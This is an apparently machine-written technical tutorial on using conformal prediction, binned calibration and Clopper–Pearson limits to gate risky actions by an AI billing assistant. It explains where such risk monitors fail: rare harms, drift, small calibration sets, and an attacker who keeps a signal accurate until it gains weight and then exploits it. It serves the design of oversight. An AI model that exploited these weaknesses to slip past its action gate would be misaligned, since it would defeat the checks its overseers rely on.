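Counting n + 1 places instead of n matters in small samples. With 20 records and a 90% target, the formula selects the 19th smallest residual, which gives coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%. Using the 18th because 18 is 90% of 20 would give coverage of only 18/21, or 86%.

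Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so without ties the coverage is also at most

$$1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

which is 0.905 for 199 records. Lei and colleagues write the last term as 2/(n + 2), because their n also counts the half of the records used for fitting.

Ties can raise coverage above this limit. If hundreds of lookups have the same score and the same outcome, their residuals are identical, and a margin covers either all of them or none. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) attributes overly cautious intervals on two Facebook datasets to ties. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) notes that a tiny amount of random noise breaks ties. Two identical calls could then get slightly different intervals, so a company that wants reproducible decisions may prefer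 to accept the extra coverage.

### How many records the method needs

With eight records and α = 0.1, k is 9, but there is no ninth residual. The formula then sets the margin to infinity, and the interval becomes the whole range from 0 to 1. A useful margin requires k to be at most n, which works out as

$$n\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}-1.$$

The calibration set needs at least 9 records for α = 0.1, 19 for α = 0.05 and 99 for α = 0.01. At the minimum, the largest residual sets the margin, so a single bad record can widen every interval.

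These minimums are enough for the guarantee, but the guarantee averages over all the calibration sets that the company might have drawn. In practice the company uses one set for weeks, and the coverage in those weeks depends on which records are in it. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows that if the records are independent draws from one distribution and there are no ties, the coverage with one fixed set follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. This is because the coverage equals the share of all future residuals that lie below $R_{(k)}$, and this share has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1.

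For 199 records the distribution is Beta(180, 20), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{180\times 20}{200^2\times 201}}\approx 0.021.$$

About nine in ten calibration sets give coverage between 0.86 and 0.93, and nearly half give less than 0.90. At 0.86, the billing company would have 1,400 misses a month instead of 1,000 until it recalibrated. Halving the spread takes about four times as many records. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 records, which typically keeps coverage between 0.88 and 0.92.

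Small values of α need more care. With the minimum of 99 records for α = 0.01, about one calibration set in seven leads to a true miss rate above 2%, twice the permitted rate.

A company that wants more assurance that its own calibration set gives the target coverage can use a larger residual. Vovk's exact calculation shows that using the 187th smallest of 199 residuals instead of the 180th gives coverage of at least 0.90 for more than 95% of calibration sets. In the example, this raises the margin from about 0.25 to 0.34. Vovk also gives a simpler rule, which lowers the α in the formula for k by $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, where δ is the accepted chance that a calibration set gives coverage below the target. With δ = 0.05, this rule uses the 198th smallest residual and gives a margin of about 0.48, so the exact calculation is worth doing for its smaller margin.

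### Wider intervals for harder calls

In the example, a margin of 0.25 is at least five times as large as any error on a reminder, yet it covers only half of the payments. Coverage still averages 90% because four calls in five are routine. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of residual the most important decision in applying the method. Two common alternatives to the plain distance let the interval's width vary.

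A scaled residual is an error divided by u, an estimate of how large errors usually are for that kind of call. The company fits u on the training records, sets q to the k-th smallest scaled residual, and gives each new call a margin of q × u. In the example, the average error is 0.025 for routine calls and 0.25 for payments. All scaled residuals lie between 0 and 2, and the 180th smallest is about 1.8, so routine calls get a margin of about 0.045 and payments about 0.45. The proof still applies because a fixed formula turns each record into its residual.

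Conformalized quantile regression replaces the single score with two models. For α = 0.1, one predicts the 5th percentile of the outcome and the other the 95th, so together they give a range. For each calibration record, the residual is the distance by which the outcome falls outside its range, or a negative number if it falls inside:

$$\max\{\text{lower}-y,\; y-\text{upper}\}.$$

The company extends every range at both ends by the k-th smallest of these. This correction widens ranges that were too narrow, but it is negative when they were too wide, so it shrinks them. The table shows the case where both models are accurate, so the correction is close to 0.

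| Method | Reminder, score 0.05 | Payment, score 0.50 | Coverage of reminders and payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain residuals | 0 to 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 100% and 50% |
| Scaled residuals | 0.005 to 0.095 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 90% and 90% |
| Quantile regression | 0.003 to 0.048 | 0.025 to 0.475 | 90% and 90% |

Quantile regression gives intervals half as long as those from scaled residuals because it places them where the outcomes fall, while scaled-residual intervals must be centered on a score that is too high.

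Romano and colleagues compared the three methods on eleven public datasets, including medical spending and bike rentals, with a target coverage of 90%. With neural networks, the average interval length was 2.16 for plain residuals, 1.81 for scaled residuals and 1.40 for quantile regression, and all three methods had coverage within 0.1 points of the target. Quantile networks without the conformal correction covered only 88.5%. None of these datasets involves risk scores, and quantile regression's advantage may be smaller when nearly every outcome is 0, because both predicted percentiles are then usually 0.

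Scaled residuals also have weaknesses. The company has to fit u on training residuals, which tend to be too small, so for a heavily fitted scorer they are a poor guide to where it will go wrong. If errors are about equally large everywhere, estimating u just adds noise. And if u is close to 0 for some calls, even moderate errors on them produce huge scaled residuals. Romano and colleagues add a constant to u to prevent this, which improved their results considerably.

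A scorer with several signals can use their disagreement as u, but disagreement is not a reliable sign of error because all the signals can be wrong together. The ratings had a standard deviation of 0.13 for the double refund and 0.27 for the payment into a thief's account, so the payment would get an interval about twice as wide. With equal weights, however, the score's error was larger for the refund, at 0.80 against 0.54.

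The gate in the billing example uses only the upper end of the interval, so the company could also let all the allowed misses fall above that end. It would sort the signed errors y − s instead of their absolute values and add the k-th smallest to each score. Because the score is never lower than the actual harm in the example, this puts the upper end slightly below the score. A payment's upper end falls from 0.75 to about 0.49, just low enough for a gate that allows anything below 0.5. Romano and colleagues describe a version of quantile regression that limits the misses on each side separately, though it lengthened their average interval from 1.40 to 1.58.

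*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) applies split conformal prediction to AI agents, but it forecasts an agent's overall quality score, not the harm of an action. For forecasts one day ahead with a target of 80%, its intervals covered 81% of outcomes and were 5% narrower than intervals that assume normally distributed changes. When all agents shared one interval width, average coverage for the 15 volatile agents was only 64.6%. Calibrating them separately raised this to 80.4% and made their intervals 22% wider. The size of this shortfall is uncertain because the reported averages are inconsistent. If the 35 stable agents were at 80% and the volatile ones at 64.6%, the overall average would be about 75%, but the paper reports 80.4%.

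### What a poor scorer gets

As the earlier example of random scores showed, a bad scorer gets the same coverage as a good one, but with wider intervals. The same would happen if a fault made the billing company's scorer rate every call 0.50, because nearly all routine calls would then have residuals between 0.45 and 0.50.

A better scorer would place its scores in the middle of each range of outcomes, at 0.025 for routine calls and 0.25 for payments. The table compares the three scorers under the gate that allows a call if the upper end of its interval is below 0.5.

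| Scorer | Margin | Coverage | Calls sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in the middle of the range | 0.125 | 90% | None |
| Original scorer | 0.25 | 90% | 20% |
| Stuck at 0.50 | 0.49 | 90% | All |

Lei and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with several kinds of regression model. Coverage was almost exactly 90% even for models that predicted very badly, but the intervals were wider when the prediction error was larger. Shafer and Vovk call a method valid if its regions contain the outcome often enough, and efficient if the regions are small. A vendor that reports 90% coverage has shown only that its intervals are valid, so a buyer also needs their widths to judge the scorer itself.

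### Starting without records

A new scorer has no calibration records, so all its intervals run from 0 to 1 and every call goes to review. For the billing assistant, that means 10,000 reviews a month, which take about 1,670 hours at ten minutes each, or the work of ten full-time employees. With the original scorer and 199 calibration records, only the 2,000 payments need review, which takes about 330 hours.

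Between those two stages, the workload depends partly on chance. With nine records, the largest residual sets the margin. If it is 0.45 or more, the upper end for routine calls reaches 0.5 and the gate again holds every call. In the example, this happens for about one in six sets of nine records, but almost never with 199 records. At α = 0.01, however, the margin settles at about 0.475 no matter how many records are added, so with this scorer the company would have to review every call permanently.

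The fastest way to get calibration records is to have people judge a random sample of early calls. Judging 199 calls takes about 33 hours, while waiting for outcomes takes at least 30 days. The company can also start with α = 0.2, which needs only four records, and lower it later. But it should fix the size of each calibration set in advance. The guarantee no longer holds if the company keeps adding records until the margin looks small enough, because this favors sets that happen to contain small residuals.

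Synthetic records, meaning calls and outcomes that a person or a language model has made up, would preserve the guarantee for real calls only if they were exchangeable with them, and nobody can establish that without real calls to compare. Suppose a vendor generates 1,800 synthetic calls on which the scorer's errors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.10. The margin is then 0.09. Coverage would be 90% on new synthetic calls, but about 84% on real traffic and only 18% on real payments. Generating more synthetic calls estimates the same wrong margin more precisely, and adding the 199 real records to the 1,800 synthetic ones barely changes it. Records from another company, a public benchmark or an earlier version of the agent carry the same risk.

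Synthetic records can still help design the scorer. The proof holds for any fixed rule for the score, so the company can fit the weights, the error estimate u or the two quantile models on synthetic records, then use its first real outcomes for calibration.

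## What the interval covers and what it leaves out

A conformal interval's margin is calculated from the distances between scores and recorded outcomes, so its guarantee covers the outcome of the next call, not the call's probability of harm. The documentation for Vaara 0.5.3 gives the guarantee as `P(true_risk in [lower, upper]) >= 1 - alpha`. This wording confuses the two, because most readers will take "true risk" to mean the chance that an action does harm.

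Split conformal prediction can't guarantee that an interval contains a call's true risk, because nobody observes that risk and the calibration records contain only outcomes. Suppose every call has a 5% chance of doing harm and a scorer gives every call a risk of 0. About 95% of the residuals are 0, so with α at 0.10 the margin is 0 and every interval is the single point 0. These intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time, which satisfies the 90% guarantee, but they never contain the true risk of 0.05.

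A scorer can also estimate the risk exactly and still produce a useless interval. If every call has a 30% chance of harm and scores 0.30, the residual is 0.30 for harmless calls and 0.70 for harmful ones. A 90% interval needs the larger margin, so it runs from 0 to 1. The interval is this wide because the outcomes are unpredictable, even though the score has no error.

### Intervals for outcomes of 0 or 1

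When outcomes can only be 0 or 1, all that matters for coverage is which of those two numbers the interval contains.

| Interval | Possible outcomes inside | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.45 | 0 | The call is harmless |
| 0.60 to 1 | 1 | The call is harmful |
| 0 to 1 | 0 and 1 | Either is possible |
| 0.35 to 0.45 | None | The interval is certain to miss |

The double refund had an interval from 0 to 0.45. An interval from 0 to 0.01 would make the same prediction about the outcome, which is no harm. The upper end of 0.45 doesn't mean that the chance of harm is at most 45%. If all calls get the same margin, the upper end is the score plus a constant. With a margin of 0.25, a gate that allows calls with upper ends below 0.5 makes the same decisions as one that allows calls with scores below 0.25.

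Often neither outcome is unlikely enough to exclude. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, consider cases where each outcome has a probability of one half. Even with unlimited data, a method with 90% coverage has to include both outcomes at least 80% of the time, because a single outcome is wrong half the time. When harm is unlikely, the interval can leave it out. If a payment has a 10% chance of going to a thief, an interval that contains only 0 (no harm) covers the outcome 90% of the time.

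### When harms are rare

At the billing company, 99% of calls are harmless. Suppose the scorer gives every harmless call a score of 0.05 and every harmful call 0.40, which separates the two kinds perfectly.

| | Harmless calls | Harmful calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per month | 9,900 | 100 |
| Score | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Residual | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 90% interval | 0 to 0.10 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| Outcomes covered | 9,900 | 0 |

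With 199 calibration records, the margin is the 180th smallest residual. It would be 0.60 only if at least 20 of the records were harmful, but on average about two are, so the margin is 0.05. The interval covers 99% of outcomes overall, well above the 90% target, but misses every harmful one. The guarantee allows 1,000 misses a month, so missing all 100 harmful outcomes would not violate it.

A gate that allows calls whose interval has an upper end below 0.5 would let all 100 harmful calls run. Vaara's default settings would send them to a person, since they allow only calls with upper ends below 0.3 and block those with upper ends above 0.7. Any limit between 0.10 and 0.45 would work here because the scores are good, but the coverage guarantee doesn't help find that limit.

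Lowering α doesn't solve the problem either. At α = 0.005, with a large calibration set, the margin rises to 0.60. The harmful calls get intervals from 0 to 1, which cover their outcomes. But the harmless calls get intervals from 0 to 0.65, and the gate now holds all 10,000 calls. The company can detect the original failure by measuring coverage separately for calls that turned out harmful. Overall coverage far above the target can also be a warning sign.

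### Coverage within groups

Marginal coverage can hide poor coverage of a group, just as it can hide missed harms. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall. Those predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for enough older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%.

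Group-wise coverage requires the intervals to meet the target coverage rate in each of several groups. Vovk achieves this by sorting the records into categories and comparing each new case only with records from its own category. The sorting rule must be fixed before calibration, and the records must still be exchangeable with the new case.

In the earlier example with 199 records, a common margin covered only half the payments. Calibrating the 159 routine calls and the 40 payments separately gives about 90% coverage in both groups, and the margins are about the same as with scaled residuals. But coverage varies more from one calibration set to another because each set is smaller. Its standard deviation is about 0.046 for the 40 payments, compared with 0.021 for a set of 199 records.

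These groups depend on information the scorer has before the call runs, so they don't necessarily help with rare harms. If all 100 harmful calls are among the month's 2,000 payments, only 5% of payments are harmful. Intervals that contain 0 for every payment then have 95% coverage among payments but miss all the harms.

### Coverage for harmful calls

Outcome-wise coverage requires the target rate among harmful calls and among harmless calls separately. Vovk calls this label conditional validity. The scorer doesn't know a new call's outcome, so it tests each possibility:

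1. It treats the call as harmful and computes the residual 1 − s. It keeps the outcome 1 if this is no larger than the k-th smallest residual among the harmful records.
2. It treats the call as harmless and computes the residual s. It keeps the outcome 0 if this is no larger than the k-th smallest residual among the harmless records.

The method calculates each k with the usual formula, using the number of records with that outcome. In the rare-harm example, every harmful record has a residual of 0.60, so the method keeps the outcome 1 for scores of at least 0.40. It keeps the outcome 0 for scores up to 0.05. As a result, it keeps only the correct outcome for every call. The company can also choose a different α for each outcome, such as 0.05 for harmful calls and 0.20 for harmless ones.

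The drawback is that only harmful records count towards the harmful side. A random sample of 199 calls contains about two of them, too few even for α = 0.10. For α = 0.01, the company needs 99 harmful records, and to find them by random sampling it would have to draw about 9,900 calls, nearly all of the month's total. Because each outcome is calibrated separately, the company can instead use all its recorded harms and a small random sample of harmless calls.

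Of the month's 100 harms, 85 are discovered within the 30-day waiting period. If the company uses half of those to learn the weights, about 42 remain for calibration, which is too few for any α below 0.023. With α at 0.10, about nine in ten calibration sets of this size would give coverage between 83% and 97% of harmful calls. The guarantee also applies only to harms like the recorded ones, so if double refunds mostly go unnoticed, the share of them covered may be much lower.

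Higher coverage of harms can also require many more reviews. Suppose the company reviews every call for which the method keeps the outcome 1, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for harmful calls and from 0 to 0.20 for harmless calls.

| Target for harmful calls | Score above which 1 stays possible | Harmful calls reviewed | Harmless calls reviewed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 80 | 0 | 13 hours |
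| 90% | 0.10 | 90 | 4,950 | 840 hours |

Raising the target from 80% to 90% catches ten more harms but requires nearly 5,000 more reviews. At the 90% target, fewer than 2% of the reviewed calls are harmful. Outcome-wise coverage therefore limits how many harms the method misses, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular call is harmful. If the company mainly wants to limit the average harm from calls that run, it can use conformal risk control to set a threshold for that directly.

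### Why no method can promise coverage for each call

Ideally, the interval would have 90% coverage for each individual call, given everything the scorer knows about it. Vovk proves that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution when exact inputs don't repeat. The combination of a payment's amount, time and surrounding text is practically unique, so the company has no records of identical calls. Records of similar calls can't provide the guarantee, because this exact payment could behave differently from them.

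For 0-or-1 outcomes with α at 0.10, such a guarantee would require the method to include each outcome at least 90% of the time, so the average call would keep at least 1.8 of the two. For outcomes on an unlimited scale, the intervals would have to be infinitely long on average. The result doesn't apply to inputs that recur exactly. If the assistant makes the same lookup thousands of times, the company can calibrate it on that lookup's own history.

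Barber and colleagues examine a weaker guarantee, that coverage holds within every group that makes up at least a certain share of cases. If the company wants 90% coverage in every group containing at least 1% of its calls, it can simply use 99.9% intervals, which miss about 10 calls in 10,000. Even if all ten misses fall in one group of 100, that group still has 90% coverage.

This takes at least 999 calibration records and usually gives very wide intervals. In the rare-harm example, the margin would be 0.60 and the gate would again hold every call. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it must protect every possible group of that size. They propose protecting a limited set of groups instead, such as patients similar to the one the doctor is treating. The billing company could choose groups by type of action and amount, but it would have no guarantee for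 groups it didn't think of.

### Why intervals for the probability stay wide

The gate's decision depends on how risky a call is, so an interval around the probability itself would be a natural choice. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studies intervals that contain this probability at least 90% of the time on average over new cases, whatever the distribution. When no exact input has a positive probability of recurring, any such interval must also contain the 0-or-1 outcome at least 90% of the time.

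Two imaginary companies show why. At the first, every call has a 50% chance of doing harm. At the second, half the calls are certain to do harm and half are certain not to, with no pattern to distinguish them. If no two calls are alike, the companies' records look the same. At the second company, each call's probability of harm equals its outcome (1 for harm, 0 for no harm), so a valid interval there must contain the outcome. A method that can't tell the companies apart must therefore give equally cautious intervals at the first.

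Barber also derives the minimum average length of these intervals. If every call has the same probability of harm t, between 0 and ½, and α is less than ½, the minimum is

$$
\ell(t,\alpha)=
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{t}{2\alpha}, & t\le\alpha,\\[2mm]
1-\dfrac{\alpha}{2t}, & t>\alpha.
\end{cases}
$$

| True probability of harm | Minimum average length, α = 0.10 | Minimum average length, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
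| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The formula doesn't include the number of records, so collecting more can't take the length below these values. With a harm rate of 1% and α = 0.10, at most a tenth of calls can have a harm probability above 0.10, since otherwise the overall rate would exceed 1%. The interval from 0 to 0.10 therefore contains the probability for at least 90% of calls. Drawing the upper end at random between 0 and 0.10 also gives 90% coverage and halves the average length to 0.05, which is Barber's minimum.

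A similar limit applies to graded outcomes. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) shows that, without assumptions about the distribution, finding a case's median outcome is as hard as predicting the outcome itself. To get narrower intervals, the company has to assume something about how risk varies between calls, or estimate the average risk of a group of calls instead.

### Grouping scores into bins

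Gupta and colleagues study the harm rate among all calls with the same score. This rate is easier to estimate than the probability for each individual call, but if scores can take any value in a range, hardly any two calls share a score, and the same problem returns. Platt scaling doesn't help because its curve maps different scores to different probabilities. It can still work well if the true relation between score and harm rate is roughly S-shaped, but it has no guarantee that holds for every distribution.

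Sorting the scores into a fixed number of bins does allow a guarantee. The harm rate in each bin is an ordinary average, and more records make its estimate more precise. For B bins, Gupta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every bin's true harm rate $\pi_b$ satisfies

$$|\pi_b-\hat\pi_b|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_b\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}}+\frac{3\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b},$$

where $\hat\pi_b$ is the observed harm rate, $N_b$ is the number of records in the bin and $\hat V_b$ is $\hat\pi_b(1-\hat\pi_b)$. With ten bins of 1,000 calls and α = 0.10, a bin without harms has a true rate of at most 1.7%. A bin with 90 harms has a rate of 9%, give or take 4.8 percentage points.

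If bins have equal width on the score scale, the highest-scoring ones may contain very few records. Gupta and colleagues recommend using separate records to choose boundaries that put about the same number of calls in each bin. If harm is rare, this can make the top bin too broad. For example, if the 100 highest-scoring calls are all harmful and the next 900 are harmless, a top bin of 1,000 calls has a harm rate of 10%. The billing company would do better with smaller bins at the top and larger ones below.

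The guarantee is for the average in a bin, so a bin can still mix safe lookups with risky payments. As with a conformal margin, the company has to fix the number of records in advance. Gupta and colleagues also provide a version of the bound that holds at every sample size, which removes this requirement.

### Upper limits on the harm rate

For a gate, the upper limit matters most, and the Clopper–Pearson method computes it directly from the binomial distribution. If a bin has h harms in n calls, the limit U is the highest harm rate at which h or fewer harms would still occur with probability at least δ:

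$$U=\max\left\{p:\sum_{i=0}^{h}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}\ge\delta\right\}.$$

Setting δ to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit. When none of the n calls causes harm, the formula reduces to $1-\delta^{1/n}$, so 300 independent calls without harm give a limit of 0.99%. Vovk notes that the same calculation bounds a classifier's error rate from its mistakes on held-out cases. The table applies the formula to the groups from the earlier isotonic regression example, assuming the company chose the group boundaries in advance.

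| Raw rating | Calls | Harmful | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 8,000 | 16 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1,000 | 24 | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Above 0.6 | 400 | 48 | 12.0% | 15.0% |

Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low. To make all four hold together with 95% confidence, the company can set δ to 0.0125 for each. A bin with no harms in 300 calls would then have a limit of about 1.4% instead of 1%.

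Independence makes a much larger difference. Suppose the 300 calls come from 30 runs of ten calls, and either every call in a run does harm or none does. The company then has only 30 independent observations, and the limit is 9.5%. Real runs are rarely this extreme, but a hidden instruction can affect many calls in the same run. Sampling one call from each run avoids this, as long as the runs are independent. Unrecorded harms also make the limit too low.

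### Venn–Abers predictors

Venn–Abers predictors give a calibrated probability and measure how much it depends on one more record. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the method as running isotonic regression twice, first with the new call added to the calibration records as harmless, then with it added as harmful. The two fitted values for the new call are the ends of the interval.

The end of the interval that corresponds to the call's true outcome is perfectly calibrated, but nobody knows in advance which end that is. *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) states this guarantee for independent observations drawn from the same distribution.

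With plenty of data, the two ends of the interval are almost equal. If a new call joins a group of 400 calls of which 48 were harmful, the fitted probabilities are 48/401 and 49/401, or 0.120 and 0.122. If it joins a group of eight calls of which one was harmful, they are 1/9 and 2/9, or 0.111 and 0.222. The interval also exposes overfitting. In the earlier example where the three highest-rated calls were all harmful, a new call rated even higher gets a fitted value of 1 if it is labeled harmful and 3/4 if it is labeled harmless. The interval of 0.75 to 1 at least shows that the estimate rests on very few records.

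A Venn–Abers interval isn't a confidence limit on the harm rate. For the group with one harm in eight calls, its upper end is 0.22, while the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 0.47. The company could use Venn–Abers to report a probability and flag scores based on little data, and use Clopper–Pearson where the gate requires a cautious upper limit. If it grades outcomes instead of recording them as 0 or 1, it can use the extension of Venn–Abers calibration in *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024).

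### A gate that uses upper limits

*Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) describes a gate of this kind for mobile networks. AI agents propose changes such as putting an underused cell to sleep, and a separate program, the executor, decides whether to release them. A logistic regression, adjusted by Platt scaling, scores each proposal. The executor then looks up the 95% Clopper–Pearson limit for that class of action and range of scores.

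If a higher score range has a lower limit than one below it, the executor uses the larger limit for the higher range. In the billing table, this would raise the third limit from 3.2% to 3.4%. An action may run only if its limit is no higher than a threshold, which before any tuning is 20% for low-risk actions, 10% for medium-risk ones and 5% for high-risk ones. In one set of experiments, no high-risk action met its threshold.

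Liu and colleagues computed the limits from simulated runs that they hadn't used to fit or calibrate the score. The simulator could also label proposals that the executor didn't release, which provided outcomes that a real company would be missing. Even so, they warn that each limit is valid only if the observations in its bin are independent and have the same probability of being unsafe. Decisions within one run may not meet those conditions. They also didn't correct for computing many limits at once.

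In a check on separate data, the observed unsafe rate exceeded the limit in one bin, where it was 0.16 on 100 observations against a limit of 0.1316. If the true rate equalled the limit, a rate at least this high would occur by chance about 24% of the time, so the check doesn't show that the limit was wrong. It doesn't confirm the limit either, because the result is also compatible with a true rate as high as 0.23.

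Liu and colleagues also compared an executor that combined these limits with hand-set rules against simpler designs. In the simulated energy-saving task, the combined executor took unsafe actions in 0.97% of decision steps. A rule that only compared the current network load with a safety margin was unsafe equally often but scored higher on energy saving (3.86 against 3.15). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limits, but it is a reason for a company to test a simple rule for each type of action before building a more elaborate gate.

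## Keeping coverage when the weights or the conditions change

Split conformal prediction requires fixed weights, but Hedge changes the weights after every recorded outcome. A scorer that learns and calibrates on the same stream of calls therefore loses the exchangeability that its coverage guarantee depends on.

Suppose the billing company from the example with routine calls and payments calibrates once and gets a margin of 0.25. After a theft, the weights shift and every payment scores 0.60 instead of 0.50. Payment outcomes are still spread evenly between 0 and 0.50, so the errors now run from 0.10 to 0.60, and the old margin covers 30% of payments instead of half. Coverage over all calls falls from 90% to 86%. If the payment scores had dropped to 0.40 instead, coverage would have risen to 94%. The company can't tell from errors measured under the old weights whether coverage will rise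 or fall.

The company stores the raw ratings of every call, so it can recompute the old residuals with the new weights. But the scorer learned those weights from the old records, so they tend to fit those records better than they fit a new call. For example, suppose five signals are each wrong on about 10% of calls, independently of each other, and the scorer follows whichever made the fewest errors on the last 20 records. On average, the chosen signal was wrong on only 3% of those records, but it will be wrong on 10% of new calls. With 2,000 records instead of 20, the 3% rises to 9.2%, so the bias shrinks as records accumulate. It shrinks slowly when harm is rare, because the scorer learns mostly from harmful calls.

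### Separate records for learning and calibration

The company could freeze the weights and calibrate only on calls made afterwards. With a 30-day waiting period, the new weights would then have no valid margin for at least a month.

The company can avoid this wait by randomly splitting the records between learning and calibration, as before. It should assign each run as a whole to one group, because calls from the same run resemble each other. After every change in the weights, it recomputes the residuals of the calibration runs and sets a new margin. The calibration records never influenced the weights, so learning doesn't make them different from a new call. The weights can therefore change every day, but the scorer learns from only half of the recorded harms.

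Plain Hedge with a fixed η can use full conformal prediction, which doesn't need a split. This works because its weights depend only on total losses, to which every record contributes in the same way. To test whether a new call could be harmless, the scorer assigns it an outcome of 0, adds it to the records, and uses the recomputed weights to calculate all n + 1 residuals. It keeps the outcome 0 if the new call's residual is among the k smallest, then repeats the test for an outcome of 1. Swapping the new call with an old one leaves the weights unchanged, so the usual proof applies. With five signals, the two recalculations take very little computing time. Fixed share and exponentiated gradient can't use this method, because their weights depend on the order of the outcomes.

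### Giving recent records more weight

These repairs still assume that the calls themselves don't change over time. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, drop that assumption and calculate how much coverage a change can cost. Each calibration record i gets a weight $a_i$ between 0 and 1, which is separate from the weights on the signals. The margin is the smallest residual such that the records at or below it hold at least a share 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes a weight of 1 for the new call, whose unknown residual counts as infinite. The coverage is then at least

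$$1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde a_i\,d_i,\qquad \tilde a_i=\frac{a_i}{1+a_1+\dots+a_n}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the residuals before and after swapping record i with the new call. This is the largest change the swap makes to the probability of any event, so it is 0 for exchangeable data and never more than 1.

A natural choice is to multiply a record's weight by a factor ρ for each step into the past. If the records are independent and the distribution moves by at most ε from one record to the next, the coverage loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, this bound is 2 percentage points. With equal weights on 5,000 records, the bound for the same drift is 50 points. If the distribution changed abruptly k records ago, the loss is at most $\rho^k$, which is about 5 points for ρ = 0.99 and k = 300.

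Lowering ρ makes the method forget faster, but the new call's own share of the weight is always more than 1 − ρ, and the margin is infinite if that share exceeds α. A finite margin therefore requires ρ above 0.90 for α = 0.10 and above 0.99 for α = 0.01.

The waiting period is a bigger problem for the billing company. If it uses half of its calls for calibration, the newest record with a confirmed outcome is already about 5,000 records old. At the same rate of drift, the distribution could have moved by 0.5 since then, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

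Barber and colleagues tested the method on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a coverage target of 90% and ρ = 0.99. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 85.2% of outcomes. Weighted intervals covered 89.0% and were about 7% wider. When the researchers shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary intervals covered 89.9%. This suggests that change over time caused the original shortfall.

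The company must choose the record weights in advance and still needs a scorer trained on separate data. For scorers that depend on the order of the records, Barber and colleagues give a version of full conformal prediction that randomly swaps the new call with an old record before fitting the scorer. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies the weighting to thresholds that limit average loss.

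### One interval per signal

Changing the weights doesn't change the signals, so the company can calibrate each signal separately and merge the five intervals into one. In a weighted majority vote, the merged interval includes an outcome if more than half the weight belongs to signals whose intervals contain it.

If the weights are fixed in advance, the signals that miss hold at most a share α of the weight on average. The merged interval misses only when that share reaches one half, which happens at most 2α of the time. For five equal votes, the limit is slightly lower. At least three signals have to miss for the vote to fail, and at α = 0.10 the five signals average at most 0.5 misses per call, so the vote fails on at most one call in six.

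*Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (2024) describes the worst case, in which either every interval is right or just enough are wrong for the vote to fail. If the five signals missed independently, the vote would fail on only 0.9% of calls. The failure rate for risk signals is probably between these two cases, because a convincing fake invoice can make several of them miss at once.

*Conformal online model aggregation* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2025) lets the voting weights change. Its method, COMA, sets them with the AdaHedge version of Hedge, using the width of each signal's interval as its loss, so signals with narrow intervals gain weight. Coverage stays at or above 1 − 2α if misses aren't positively correlated with weight across the signals. This condition roughly holds in the paper's experiments, but it would fail if an attacker kept a signal accurate until its weight was high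 and then exploited it.

Rewarding narrow intervals is also risky when harm is rare. A broken signal stuck at 0 is correct for the 99% of calls that are harmless, so its interval has no width. COMA would give that signal almost all the weight, and the merged interval would then miss every harmful call while covering 99% of outcomes.

In *Improving Coverage in Combined Prediction Sets with Weighted p-values*, Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2025) merge the p-values behind the intervals instead. For each possible outcome, a signal's p-value is the share of calibration residuals larger than the one that outcome would produce, with a small correction for the new call. The method takes a weighted average of the p-values and keeps the outcome if the average is above α. If the weights are fixed and the largest is v, the miss rate is at most α times the smaller of 1/v and 2. If the weights are learned,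 the method multiplies the average by a correction factor.

| Merge | Weights | Coverage at α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five equal signals | Fixed | At least 83.3% |
| Majority vote with any weights | Fixed | At least 80% |
| COMA | Learned | At least 80% if misses and weights aren't positively correlated |
| Average p-value, largest weight 0.8 | Fixed | At least 87.5% |
| Average p-value with correction factor | Learned | At least 90% if the factor is large enough |

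A company that needs 90% coverage from a majority vote can calibrate each signal at α = 0.05, though this widens the intervals. Merging the intervals keeps coverage when the weights change, but coverage can still fail when conditions change, because each signal's interval relies on exchangeable records.

### Adjusting the miss rate after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give up exchangeability altogether. Their method, adaptive conformal inference or ACI, replaces the fixed α in the margin formula with a value $\alpha_t$ that changes after each outcome:

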